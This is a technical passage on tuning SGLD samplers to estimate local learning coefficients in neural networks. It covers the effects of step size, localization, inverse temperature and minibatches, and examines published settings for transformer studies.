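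This pattern is hard to interpret as a change in degeneracy. At epoch 40, the corrected estimate ranged from 65 at the strongest localization to 840 at the weakest. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss that a linear slope would produce, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 cases. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a chosen scale, not an estimate of the LLC. The evidence is also limited to one network design on one dataset, in a preprint that other groups have yet to test. The slope formula is more certain because anyone can check it by hand.

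The ordinary estimate uses the average loss instead of the variance. Minibatches affect it in three places, and only the noise in the recorded losses averages out. The noise at epoch 40 implies that the loss on a single image has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the average loss over a batch of 1,024 has an error of about 0.014. Multiplying by nβ = 10,000 gives an error of about 141 for one draw. If the batches are independent, the error in the average falls to about 14 over 100 draws and about 0.5 over 70,000.

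The batch that supplied the gradient can also be used to measure the loss, because SGLD computes the loss before that batch has moved the weights. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the loss both on the gradient's batch and on a new one. In both cases, the batch sizes they tried made a negligible difference to the estimates.

Noise in the gradient changes where the chain goes, so taking more draws doesn't remove the extra spread (the factor 1 + r on a quadratic loss). Cai's correction doesn't remove this error either, as the preprint acknowledges, because it only changes how the loss is measured at weights the chain has already visited.

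Noise in the baseline doesn't average out. If single-image losses vary as much at the checkpoint as they do along the chain, a baseline from one batch of 1,024 images has a typical error of 141 at epoch 40, where the estimate is 253. Cai computed the checkpoint loss on all 60,000 training images, which removes the problem. If that takes too much compute, one can compute the baseline and the loss at each draw on the same fixed set of images. Images with high loss at w* mostly have high loss nearby too, so much of the error cancels in the difference.

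## Small transformers: grid sweeps and loss traces

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a transformer, so researchers choose the settings by running the sampler many times and looking at how the sampled loss behaves. Hoogland and colleagues describe in an appendix how they did this for two small transformers. One is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns in-context linear regression. Each of its input sequences contains noisy pairs (x, y) from one random linear function, and the model predicts each y from the pairs before it.

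### A rule of thumb for ε, γ and β

The rule starts with the step size, which should be large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain but small enough to keep the chain stable. Within those limits, γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to lower loss, and β should be as large as possible without exceeding 1/log n.

As in the quadratic example, a small γ and a large β reduce the error from the spring but make sampling slower. The smallest safe γ also depends on the chain length, because a longer chain has more time to escape. The rule therefore has no single solution until the number of steps is fixed.

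Hoogland and colleagues kept β far below its upper limit and based nβ on the batch size instead of the dataset size.

### The grid

To find settings for the regression transformer, they swept over the rescaled coefficients. With the signs that make the loss fall, the update is

$$\Delta w = -\tilde\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \tilde\gamma\,(w^*-w) + \mathcal{N}(0,\varepsilon)$$

The published figure has 24 panels with six loss traces each, so it covers 144 combinations of ε, β̃ and γ̃. Each trace is about 4,000 steps long, so even with one chain per combination, the sweep takes as many steps as 11 or 12 of the final estimates. The guide gives no numerical score for choosing among the combinations, so the choice depends on the rule of thumb and how the traces look.

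This form of the update makes one mistake easy. On a quadratic loss, a step multiplies the distance from w* by 1 − β̃h − γ̃, apart from the noise, so the chain is stable as long as

$$\tilde\beta h + \tilde\gamma < 2$$

With β̃ and γ̃ held fixed, the stability limit doesn't depend on the step size ε. At β̃ = γ̃ = 0.01, the limit is a curvature of about 200. If a trace explodes, lowering ε without changing β̃ and γ̃ only reduces the noise and raises nβ, so the chain still diverges. One has to lower β̃ or, if the spring is very strong, γ̃. In the standard notation, lowering ε does work, because it lowers both β̃ and γ̃.

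According to the text, the figure shows final checkpoints, but according to its caption, it shows training step 27,072 of about 500,000. The earlier step may have been a better choice, because the regression transformer's total curvature peaked near step 20,000, and high curvature makes a given step size unstable.

Hoogland and colleagues also tried the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can diverge earlier. They attribute the divergence to a more complex geometry, but on a quadratic loss higher curvature alone can cause it. They also measured the largest curvature throughout training, using a batch of 1,024 sequences. With such a curve, one could run the grid first at the checkpoint where curvature peaks, since a step size that is stable there is probably stable elsewhere. A second test should use a checkpoint where the loss is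 still falling steeply, because that causes different errors.

### Reading the traces

To see whether a chain has converged, Hoogland and colleagues plot a running estimate on top of the traces of the individual chains. After τ steps it is

$$\hat\lambda_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(\tau-1)\,\hat\lambda_{\tau-1} + n\beta\big(L(w_\tau) - L(w^*)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat\lambda_0 = 0$$

This is the estimate from a chain that stops at step τ, with no burn-in. With several chains, one averages the new term over them at each step.

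They illustrate three failures, each with its own shape and cause.

| Shape | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate grows without bound | The gradient term is too large | Lower ε, or lower nβ |
| The estimate is still climbing when the chain ends | ε is too small | Raise ε, or run a longer chain |
| The estimate falls and becomes negative | The spring is too weak, so the chain escapes | Raise γ |

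The running estimate responds slowly, so the traces of the individual chains are needed too. Suppose nβ times the rise in loss averages 100 for the first 1,000 steps, and then the chain escapes and the average drops to 40. The trace drops at once, but the running estimate is still 94.5 100 steps later and only reaches 70 after 1,000 steps at the new level, which looks like a gentle drift. A steady climb is also harder to see in the running estimate, because it rises at half the slope of the trace.

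The running estimate includes the initial climb. If every direction relaxes in 250 steps, the estimate is still 5% too low after 5,000 steps, even though the chain converged much earlier. It therefore helps to plot a second running estimate that starts after burn-in.

Raising γ doesn't correct a negative estimate that comes from a slope at the checkpoint instead of an escape.

### Tests of dataset size and batch size

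The LLC theory uses the loss on the whole dataset, but a sampler uses only the examples it draws. To find out how many examples a sampler needs, Hoogland and colleagues ran the regression transformer's chains on ten datasets of 1,024 to 524,288 sequences. They used 8 chains of 2,000 steps, with ε = 0.0003, β̃ = γ̃ = 0.01 and batches of 1,024. The estimates quickly approached a constant value as the dataset grew.

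With β̃ and ε fixed, nβ was about 67 for every dataset. Under the rule β = 1/log n, nβ would have risen from about 148 to about 40,000, and the test would have mixed the effects of more data and a different posterior.

A small dataset can lower the estimate because w* is slightly off the minimum of the loss on that sample. If the gradient variance equals the curvature, as in the earlier rule for minibatch noise, this offset raises the loss at w* above the minimum by the same amount in every direction. Each direction's contribution to the estimate then falls by a fraction of about nβ divided by the number of examples. At nβ = 67, the reduction is 6.5% for 1,024 sequences and 0.01% for 524,288. A larger nβ would need proportionally more data to keep the reduction the same.

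Changing the batch size had no noticeable effect in a test of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 sequences at eight checkpoints. This is expected, because by the earlier rule, minibatch noise at a batch size of 1,024 causes only about 6.5% as much error as the step size does. The test therefore doesn't show that batches of 32 would be safe. For the language model, which used batches of 100 with an nβ of 21.7, the same ratio is 22%.

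They also tested whether the choice of loss affects the estimates. The training loss averages the error over all prefixes of a sequence, and because these prefixes overlap, it is not a proper log-likelihood for independent examples. Sampling with a proper log-likelihood, which uses contexts of random length, did not change the order of the checkpoints. The values also barely changed, except at the final checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher estimate.

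### The same random seed at every checkpoint

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so every set of chains receives the same sequence of added noise and, if the batch size stays the same, the same sequence of batches. The resulting curve over training is smoother than with separate seeds. On their logarithmic time axis, the difference is barely noticeable for most of training but clearly visible towards the end.

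Sharing a seed makes the curve smoother because neighbouring checkpoints then have similar random errors, which mostly cancel when one compares the checkpoints. For the regression transformer, repeating the whole estimate with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. With independent seeds, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 5.9. If sharing a seed gave the two errors a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation would fall to 1.9.

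A correlation that high is plausible. On a quadratic loss with small steps and long chains, the correlation is still 0.94 when the total pull in a direction doubles from one checkpoint to the other. It is lower if the stiff directions themselves change, because different parts of the noise then act along them.

Sharing a seed doesn't make any single estimate more accurate. Each one still has a standard deviation of 4.2, and most of the curve may be too high or too low by a similar amount. A smooth curve can therefore make the estimates look more precise than they are, especially to someone who judges the error by how much the curve jumps between checkpoints. The spread between chains is a better guide to the error. If the average of 10 independent chains has a standard deviation of 4.2, a single chain has one of about 13.

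Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place the boundaries between training stages where the slope is close to zero. Calculating a slope magnifies random jumps between checkpoints, so sharing a seed across checkpoints is sensible. But the shared error can change slowly as the network changes, which could move a boundary or create one. Recomputing the entire curve with a second seed would test for this.

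They trained five copies of each model with different initial weights and batch orders, and the first four language-model stages appeared in all five. This is reassuring on this point because a different initialization arranges the weights differently, so the same sampler noise would affect each network in an unrelated way. The late part of the language-model curve was less consistent, and they draw no conclusions from its finer structure.

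### Chain lengths and compute

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint and kept every step as a draw. Computing the curve took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the two-layer model and about 125 hours for a one-layer version. For further training runs of the two-layer model they used fewer chains, and each run took about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI accelerator.

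The regression transformer needed longer chains. Sampling used 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with the first 1,000 steps of each discarded, and took up to 72 CPU-hours per training run.

A chain of 200 steps with no burn-in is workable here because the localization is strong. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 100, even a flat direction relaxes in 10 steps, so including the initial rise in loss lowers the estimate by about 5% at most.

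The one-layer model used a larger step size and an even stronger spring, ε = 0.003 and γ = 300. The spring adds to the stiffness a of every direction and alone brings εa to 0.9, which inflates every contribution by at least 29%. The corresponding minimum for the two-layer model is 2.6%. The traces would not show this inflation, because the chains are stable and converge almost at once.

### Conflicting numbers in the published settings

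The study appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In this version, the text and the table now agree on γ = 100 for the two-layer language model, but several other conflicts remain.

- **nβ for the regression transformer.** The text says that nβ is the batch size divided by its logarithm, which is 148 for batches of 1,024. The table gives 66.7. That is exactly what β̃ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0003 imply, so 66.7 is almost certainly the value they used. The language model does follow the batch-size rule.
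- **γ for the regression transformer.** The tests of batch and dataset size used γ̃ = 0.01. The paper defines γ̃ as εγ/4, which gives γ = 133, but the table says 13.3. Either a decimal point slipped or the main experiments used a weaker spring than the tests.
- **A factor of two.** The printed update has γ/2 where the localized posterior requires γ. If the code does the same, a nominal γ of 13.3 acts like 6.7 in the standard notation, and the language models' springs are half as strong as stated.
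- **Signs.** With L as the loss, the printed update moves the chain towards higher loss and away from w*. The chains obviously didn't do this, so these are printing errors.
- **The language model's data.** The text describes a separate sampling set of 1 million lines, while the table gives 13 million.

The uncertainty about γ matters most. The coefficient γ̃ acts directly on the weights, so in the standard notation γ̃ = 0.01 always means γ = 2γ̃/ε, or about 67. The regression transformer's γ could therefore be 67, 13.3 or 6.7. On a quadratic loss, a direction contributes half of its share when its curvature is 1, 0.2 or 0.1 respectively. To reproduce the estimates, it is better to take the settings from the code that Hoogland and colleagues have released.

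### Choosing a step size from a plateau

A later study by Liam Carroll and colleagues, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a more explicit criterion. Their transformers also have two layers and learn linear regression, but have 2.65 million weights. They trained one transformer for each of many values of M, the number of different linear functions in the training data. A transformer can memorize the functions when M is small, but learns a general method, ridge regression, when M is large. For some values in between, it first approaches ridge regression and later moves towards memorizing. Carroll and colleagues used LLC estimates to study why.

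They swept over ε and nβ for a few training runs and checkpoints and plotted the estimate against ε, with one curve for each nβ. They looked for a range where the estimate hardly depends on ε, between the step sizes that barely move the chain and those that make it diverge. This range appears as a plateau with a bend, or elbow. They cite *Hyperparameter tuning for local learning coefficient estimation*, a 2024 master's thesis by A. K. Xu at the University of Melbourne, for this criterion.

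Among the settings on a plateau, they first chose the largest nβ, to get closer to the theoretical n/log n, and then the largest ε, so that the chains could be shorter. This gave ε = 0.00005 and nβ = 30, the setting converted in the notation table. This nβ is still far below n/log n, which would be about 8 million if n counts all 153.6 million training sequences.

The sweep used chains with 500 steps of burn-in and 1,000 draws. After looking at the loss traces, Carroll and colleagues chose 8 chains of 4,000 steps for the final estimates, discarding the first 2,500. The estimates took about one TPU-hour per training run.

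The final runs use longer chains than the sweep, so comparing their estimates at the same setting tests the plateau without extra runs. On a quadratic loss, a direction too soft to relax contributes in proportion to the number of steps. The kept draws come from around step 1,000 in the sweep and around step 3,250 in the final runs, so such a direction would contribute about 3.25 times as much in the latter. If the two estimates agree, soft directions were adding little in either. If the final estimate is clearly higher, the sweep's plateau only separated the contribution of the stiff directions from that of the soft ones, like the false plateau in the two-direction example.

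### Convergence checks

Carroll and colleagues also applied three numerical checks to the draws. One of these, the Geweke diagnostic, compares the average of the first 10% of the kept draws with the average of the last 50% and divides the difference by its expected random error. Values between −2 and 2 are normally acceptable. Most of their chains had values well outside this range, but they disregarded the result because the differences between the averages were tiny in practical terms.

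As a replacement, they introduced the relative percentage difference (RPD), which divides the same difference by the overall average:

$$\text{RPD} = \frac{\text{mean of last 50\%} - \text{mean of first 10\%}}{\text{overall mean}} \times 100\%$$

It was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were the ones whose traces also looked unconverged, mainly final checkpoints of models trained on few functions.

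With enough draws, the Geweke diagnostic can detect a drift that is too small to matter, which is a fair reason to replace it. But one of the RPD's two weaknesses is that its denominator includes the baseline when it is calculated from the raw loss. When the sampled loss averages 10% above the baseline, a 1% change in the loss changes the estimate by 11%. Subtracting the baseline first removes this problem.

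More seriously, a small drift now doesn't rule out a large rise later. A direction whose contribution is still growing in proportion to time has an RPD of 32% over the kept draws, so with an overall RPD of 1%, such directions could make up about 3% of the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 100, and 3 of it comes from directions with a curvature of 0.001. At these settings, only about 1,200 such directions would be needed, in a model with 2.65 million weights. Each has reached less than 1% of its final contribution, and together they would eventually contribute about 460. The chain would need several hundred thousand steps to show this rise.

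The last check, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values below about 1.1 or 1.2 usually indicate that the chains agree. The check is most informative when the chains start far apart, because agreement then means that they no longer depend on their starting points. Chains for LLC estimation all start at w*, so they can agree just because none has moved far from it.

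Carroll and colleagues call their choice a compromise. They could have tuned each checkpoint separately, but they wanted the same settings for every run so that they could compare the estimates fairly. With these settings, the chains converged well for most models but didn't converge for those trained on few functions, so the sampling error still differs between models.

### The two regression settings compared

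The table puts both regression settings into the standard notation, with the published γ of 13.3 for the earlier study. The last three rows come from the quadratic formulas.

| | Hoogland and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | about 50,000 | 2.65 million |
| Step size ε | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Localization strength γ | 13.3 (67 in the tests) | 0.01 |
| nβ | 66.7 | 30 |
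| Chains × steps | 10 × 5,000 | 8 × 4,000 |
| Burn-in | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Largest stable curvature | about 200 | about 2,700 |
| Curvature at which a direction contributes half its share | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Typical movement of a free weight | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The later chains remain stable at curvatures 13 times as high because their step size and nβ are smaller. The two settings include nearly the same range of curvatures, even though their localization strengths differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Localization determines which low-curvature directions contribute to the estimate in the earlier study, but it has almost no effect within the later study's 4,000 steps, so the chain length determines them there.

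The difference matters when the chain length changes. With γ = 13.3, even a flat direction relaxes in 250 steps, so the earlier chains have nearly settled in every direction by the end of burn-in. On a quadratic loss, running them ten times longer would leave the estimate about the same, whereas the later chains would give a higher estimate if they ran longer. Two estimates made with the later settings are therefore comparable only if the number of steps and the burn-in also match, and a reader can learn almost nothing from γ = 0.01 alone about what the estimate includes.

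### Stable and correct are different

A plateau in ε is good evidence that the step size is not causing much error in the directions that have already relaxed, but it doesn't show that the estimate equals the LLC. In the two-direction example at γ = 1, every sufficiently small step size would give an estimate of 0.54 with a long enough chain, although the LLC is 1.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* shows the same problem in a trained network. The study estimated the network's LLC repeatedly, changing only the sampler's settings. At each of several fixed step sizes, the estimate varied log-linearly with γ. It did not level off over any range of γ, so finding a plateau in ε would not have helped anyone choose γ.

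The study attributes the relationship to the volume available to the sampler, which grows quickly as γ decreases. The quadratic formula suggests, more specifically, that if a network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in γ suppresses the same number of additional directions and lowers the estimate by the same amount. The study concludes that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical LLCs and can be compared with each other only if they use the same settings.

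There is some evidence that a sampler that works over a wide range of step sizes can also give correct estimates. *From Global to Local* tested several samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, where the LLC is known. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were less sensitive to the step size than the others and accurate over a wider range. Checking their accuracy required knowing the LLC. For a transformer, where the LLC is unknown, one could see only that the estimates agree across step sizes.

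The estimate should plateau as some settings vary, but not necessarily as others do. Cai makes this distinction in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, treating the localization radius as an index of scale and the chain length as a consistency check. Lengthening the chain should eventually stop changing the estimate, because it only improves the sampling of a fixed distribution. The same is true of larger batches, and of smaller steps if the chain gets proportionally longer. Changing γ or nβ changes the distribution, so the estimate may keep moving for good reason. If it does, stability can't identify a correct value on the curve, and γ and nβ have to be reported as part of what was measured.

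## Sequence models sampled at different inverse temperatures

For nβ, at least, there is a theoretical value. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate approaches the true coefficient as the dataset grows, and Lau and colleagues adopted this value. Studies of language models mostly use an nβ hundreds or thousands of times smaller. One can regard their results as biased estimates of the LLC or as correct measurements of a coarser quantity.

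### The conditions behind β = 1/log n

Watanabe considered β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. In the notation used here, with the baseline at the minimum of the population loss, his main theorem becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \lambda + U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\beta}{2}} + O(\beta)$$

U_n is a random variable that depends on the dataset and has mean zero. Since β falls as n grows, both error terms vanish in the limit and the estimate is asymptotically unbiased, but it converges slowly. If λ is 100 and the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the middle term has a standard deviation of up to 1.9 for a million examples and up to 1.6 for a billion. On a quadratic bowl, the last term lowers the estimate by a fraction β on average, which is 7% for a million examples.

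The theorem has several conditions.

- The weights lie in a closed, bounded region, and the prior over them is smooth.
- The loss is a negative log-likelihood of independent examples and varies analytically with the weights. The kinks of a ReLU network violate this.
- Near the optimum, the average of the log-ratio between the best model's probabilities and the current model's is at least a constant times its mean square. This holds if the model can represent the true distribution, or if it has a single best set of weights with positive curvature in every direction. Watanabe notes that it generally fails for degenerate models that cannot represent the truth, which presumably includes every language model.
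- The average is over the exact posterior, so the theorem doesn't cover any error made by SGLD.

Watanabe chose β₀ = 1 to estimate the Bayes free energy, a score for comparing statistical models. Its two leading terms are nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ denotes the best weights. At β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n over the posterior has the same two leading terms, so a single sampling run is enough. To estimate λ alone, any constant β₀ works equally well in the limit.

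*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, cites the freedom to choose the constant β₀ as the justification for using other inverse temperatures. This doesn't justify all of current practice. If nβ stays at 30 while the dataset grows, β₀ shrinks towards zero and the posterior never concentrates at the minimum, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimate to approach λ.

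### Replacing the dataset size with the batch size

Hoogland and colleagues object to β = 1/log n on practical grounds. As n grows, nβ = n/log n grows too, and the step size must shrink to keep the update stable. They say the gradient term eventually outweighs the added noise, so the sampler needs larger batches to reduce gradient noise and longer chains to explore the posterior. They propose nβ = m/log m instead, where m is the minibatch size. With a million examples and batches of 1,024, this lowers nβ from about 72,000 to about 148.

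The quadratic formulas suggest that most of this extra computation comes from using minibatches. With exact gradients and weak localization, one can shrink ε in proportion to 1/(nβ) without lengthening the chain, because the larger factor nβ on the loss gradient offsets the smaller step. With minibatches of 1,024, gradient noise at nβ = 72,000 causes about 70 times as much error as the step size, so one needs batches about 70 times larger or chains about 70 times longer. If nβ is instead set by the m/log m rule, gradient noise causes only 14% as much error as the step size.

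But the rule makes the sampled distribution depend on the batch size, so using a larger batch to reduce gradient noise also changes what is being measured. Hoogland and colleagues used batches of 100 for their language models, the most that fitted in memory, which gives nβ = 21.7. With enough memory for batches of 1,024, the same rule would give 148. If γ stayed at 100, the curvature at which a direction contributes half its share would then fall from 4.6 to 0.68.

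Watanabe's theorem doesn't support the rule either, since its n is the number of examples that define the loss, and the theorem doesn't involve minibatches. The closest connection is Hoogland and colleagues' remark that β multiplies the effective size of the dataset. On that view, m/log m is the value Watanabe would assign to a dataset with only m examples.

Some later studies set nβ directly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses nβ = 30 with batches of 16, where the batch rule would give 5.8. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses nβ = 300 for the language model Gemma 2 9B. Both sample the localized posterior to compute susceptibilities, which measure how the sampled losses respond to small changes in the data. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 for LLC estimates on Pythia-6.9B. Outside language modelling, *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* still uses β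 = 1/log n.

| Setting | nβ | γ | Curvature at which a direction contributes half its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, larger linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 |
| *Embryology of a Language Model* | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |

### A loss that looks different at different temperatures

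In the first section, the factor nβ in the estimator exactly cancelled the effect of temperature, because the loss followed one power law at every height. The simplest loss for which this fails has a weak quadratic term and a quartic one:

$$L(w) = \frac{\mu}{2}w^2 + w^4$$

The LLC is ½ for any positive μ because the quadratic term is larger than the quartic term close enough to zero. If most of the samples fall farther out, where the quartic term is larger, the estimate is close to ¼.

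To find where the change happens, substitute w = x/(nβ)^(1/4). With a negligible spring, the exponent of the posterior becomes

$$n\beta L = \frac{\mu\sqrt{n\beta}}{2}\,x^2 + x^4$$

The estimate therefore depends only on μ√(nβ). The two terms have equal coefficients when nβ = 4/μ², which is 40,000 for μ = 0.01. Numerical integration gives the following estimates for a perfect sampler.

| nβ | LLC estimate for μ = 0.01 |
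|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 148 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 40,000 | 0.37 |
| 72,000 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

The batch rule gives a value close to ¼, and even the standard rule for a million examples gives only 0.39. The value changes so gradually that a sweep from 30 to 148 would show an almost perfect plateau at half the true value.

Whether this is a serious error depends on what the estimate is for. The two terms are equal at |w| = 0.07, where the loss is only 0.00005 above its minimum, and the true LLC describes the shape of the loss below roughly that height. For most purposes, a difference that small is negligible, and ¼ describes how the loss behaves over any change large enough to matter.

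The spring has to be weak for either answer to appear. At γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7, it holds w so close to zero that this direction contributes about 0.007. Sweeping nβ at a fixed γ therefore changes both the loss level one examines and the spring's share of the pull on w.

### Modes of the data distribution

Chen and Murfet connect temperature to patterns in text. They arrange the probabilities of each continuation y after each context x in a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, with each context weighted by its frequency. This splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes, each with a singular value that measures its size.

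The simplest example is a pair of tokens, x and y, where x is always followed by y and y never follows anything else. Such a pair is a mode by itself, and its singular value is the square root of its frequency. A pair that makes up one in 10,000 of all token pairs has a singular value of 0.01.

Dropping the modes with small singular values gives a simplified distribution of text, and with it a simplified loss. Chen and Murfet ask when LLC estimation can tell the two losses apart. They imagine two chains with the same noise, one on each loss, and assume that everywhere the chains go, the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. Let M be the largest rate at which the gradient changes, which is the largest curvature on a smooth loss, and let Q be the largest gradient norm. With a constant step size and very large samples, the two LLC estimates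 then differ by less than

$$n\beta\,\frac{QA}{\gamma/n\beta - M} + 2n\beta B$$

The first term comes from the chains drifting apart, which the spring limits, and the second from evaluating two different losses at the same weights.

For the Pythia-6.9B settings, γ/nβ is 30. Chen and Murfet think a Q below 10 is reasonable, based on gradient norms from training language models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. If M is 15, the bound is 6.7A + 20B, so the two estimates would differ by less than 1 if A were below 0.075 and B below 0.025.

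Chen and Murfet's argument about temperature starts from the factor nβ, which appears in both terms of the bound. If nβ rises, A and B must fall to keep the bound the same, so the simplified distribution has to include smaller modes, while at a lower nβ it can omit larger modes without a detectable effect. They conclude that the inverse temperature sets the resolution at which the estimate measures the loss, and that raising it makes the estimate sensitive to rarer pairs of tokens.

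The paper contains no experiment that varies the temperature. Chen and Murfet extracted modes from the Pile, a large collection of text. For single-token contexts and continuations, the largest mode predicts a comma after words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly", with a singular value of 33.89. With two-token contexts, the seventh mode predicts "to" after "in response" and "in order", at 46.18, and the sixteenth predicts a closing bracket, at 22.45. These examples make it plausible that modes correspond to recognizable patterns. However, the singular values come from a matrix without the frequency weighting, which would keep them all at or below 1, so they can't be used in the theorem or to determine which modes an estimate would count at a given nβ.

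### How far the theorem goes

The theorem requires γ/nβ to be larger than M, so the localization term must pull harder than the loss even in the direction where the loss curves most. On a quadratic loss, every direction then contributes less than ¼, and the estimate is less than half the LLC. The proof needs this condition to keep the two chains close to each other, whatever the shape of the loss. Raising nβ at a fixed γ eventually violates the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply at the low temperatures where the estimate would approach the LLC.

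Real networks may not meet the condition. For the Pythia-6.9B settings, it requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature estimates for large transformers, but they cite a largest curvature of 150 for a trained image classifier with 270,000 weights. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120 but make the spring even more dominant. They also acknowledge that the theorem may need large minibatches.

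The argument also has a gap, because an upper bound on the difference between two losses shows when they must look alike, but not that they look different once the bound becomes loose. At M = 10, doubling nβ from 10 to 20 makes the first term eight times larger, mostly because the spring then barely constrains the worst case. The increase needn't reflect any finer detail in the estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) credits Chen and Murfet with proving that temperature controls resolution, which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

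A simpler argument supports the same idea without requiring strong localization. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss, so if the loss is a sum of parts, each part contributes nβ times its own average rise. Suppose a rare pair of tokens makes up one in 10,000 predictions, and losing the ability to predict it would raise the loss on those predictions by at most 5. The average loss then rises by at most 0.0005. At nβ = 30, the pair can add at most 0.015 to the estimate, even if sampling completely removes the network's ability to predict it. At nβ = 72,000, the limit is 36, which is too high to be a useful constraint. A low nβ therefore makes each rare pattern's contribution very small, although thousands of them together could still matter.

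Chen and Murfet also use their theory to explain why estimates are stable at checkpoints that aren't minima. Such a checkpoint might be a minimum of the simplified loss, which includes only the patterns the network has already learned. They don't claim to have settled this. If so, A must be larger than the gradient norm of the full loss at the checkpoint, which one can measure. A gradient norm of 1 would make the first term of the Pythia bound at least 6.7 under the assumptions above. Strong localization, which the theorem already assumes, explains the stability more directly.

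### Temperature as bias and temperature as resolution

A small nβ biases an estimate of the LLC, even with perfect sampling. Cai takes this position in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, which reserves the symbol λ for the low-temperature limit at a stationary point and treats anything measured at a finite temperature as a separate quantity.

According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, any inverse temperature should be valid in principle, because the factor nβ should cancel its effect, but in practice the estimates depend on which value is used. The paper's estimates for the Pythia models, which have millions to billions of weights, are in the hundreds. It mostly compares checkpoints of a single model at fixed settings, on the stated hypothesis that temperature doesn't distort such comparisons.

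That hypothesis can fail. Suppose one checkpoint has ten directions like the mixed one above, with μ = 0.01, and another has eight ordinary quadratic directions. Their LLCs are 5 and 4. At nβ = 148 the estimates are 2.6 and 4, so the order is reversed, and it stays reversed until nβ reaches about 90,000. Measuring both checkpoints with the same settings therefore doesn't ensure that the estimates rank them by LLC.

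Someone who treats temperature as bias should use the largest nβ at which the sampler still works and report estimates at several smaller values to show the trend. One value is enough only if the estimate has stopped changing over a wide range, and the mixed example shows how wide that range may need to be. Watanabe also proved that one can estimate λ from two temperatures without a baseline loss:

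$$\lambda \approx \frac{\bar L_1 - \bar L_2}{1/(n\beta)_1 - 1/(n\beta)_2}$$

Here L̄₁ and L̄₂ are the average sampled losses at the two temperatures. This estimate removes the error from a noisy baseline but not the bias from a high temperature. For the mixed direction at nβ = 148 and 10,000, it gives 0.26, the same as the hotter run alone.

If temperature is a choice of resolution, no single nβ is correct, and the result is the full curve of estimates against nβ. An estimate at one nβ is still a legitimate measurement, as long as researchers report nβ and γ with it and compare it only with estimates made at the same values. The batch rule is a poor choice here because two groups with different hardware would unintentionally measure at different resolutions. According to Chen and Murfet, researchers have hardly studied the effect of β in transformers beyond choosing a setting, so the claim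 that such a curve reveals patterns in the data is still untested.

These two views are compatible, because an estimate at nβ = 30 can be badly biased for the LLC and still describe the loss accurately at a height that matters in practice. A change with nβ that comes from the sampler would undermine both. Watanabe also showed that the exact average loss always falls as β rises, which provides one check. If the average sampled loss rises with nβ at a fixed γ, the chains are not sampling the localized posterior accurately.

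A sweep is easier to interpret if it holds γ/nβ and εnβ fixed. The SGLD update then has the same gradient and spring terms at every temperature, and only the added noise changes. At the minimum of a quadratic loss, with exact gradients, the estimate, the number of steps to converge and the step-size error would stay the same. Any change in the estimate must come from the shape of the loss, a slope at w*, or minibatch noise. A slope in a quadratic loss lowers the estimate in proportion to nβ. Increasing the batch size in proportion to nβ keeps the effect of minibatch noise constant. A second sweep, over γ at a fixed nβ, measures how much the estimate depends on directions with low curvature.

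## Attention heads in language models: how far the step size can vary

An LLC estimate can cover one part of a network instead of the whole. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates it for single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Tracking 16 heads across 100 checkpoints takes 1,600 sets of chains, too many to tune by hand, so the step size has to work for all of them or fail in a way that is easy to notice.

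### Sampling one head

Split the weights into those of the head, v, and all the others, u. The others stay at their trained values u*, and the localized posterior covers v alone:

$$p(v) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(u^*,v) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

In practice, the sampler computes an ordinary SGLD step and drops the part that would change u. It still records the loss of the whole network.

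The coefficients of the parts needn't add up to the coefficient of the whole. If L = (w₁ + w₂)², each weight has a coefficient of ½ when the other is fixed, but the two together also have ½, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If L = w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, each has a coefficient of 0 when the other is fixed, but the two together have ½.

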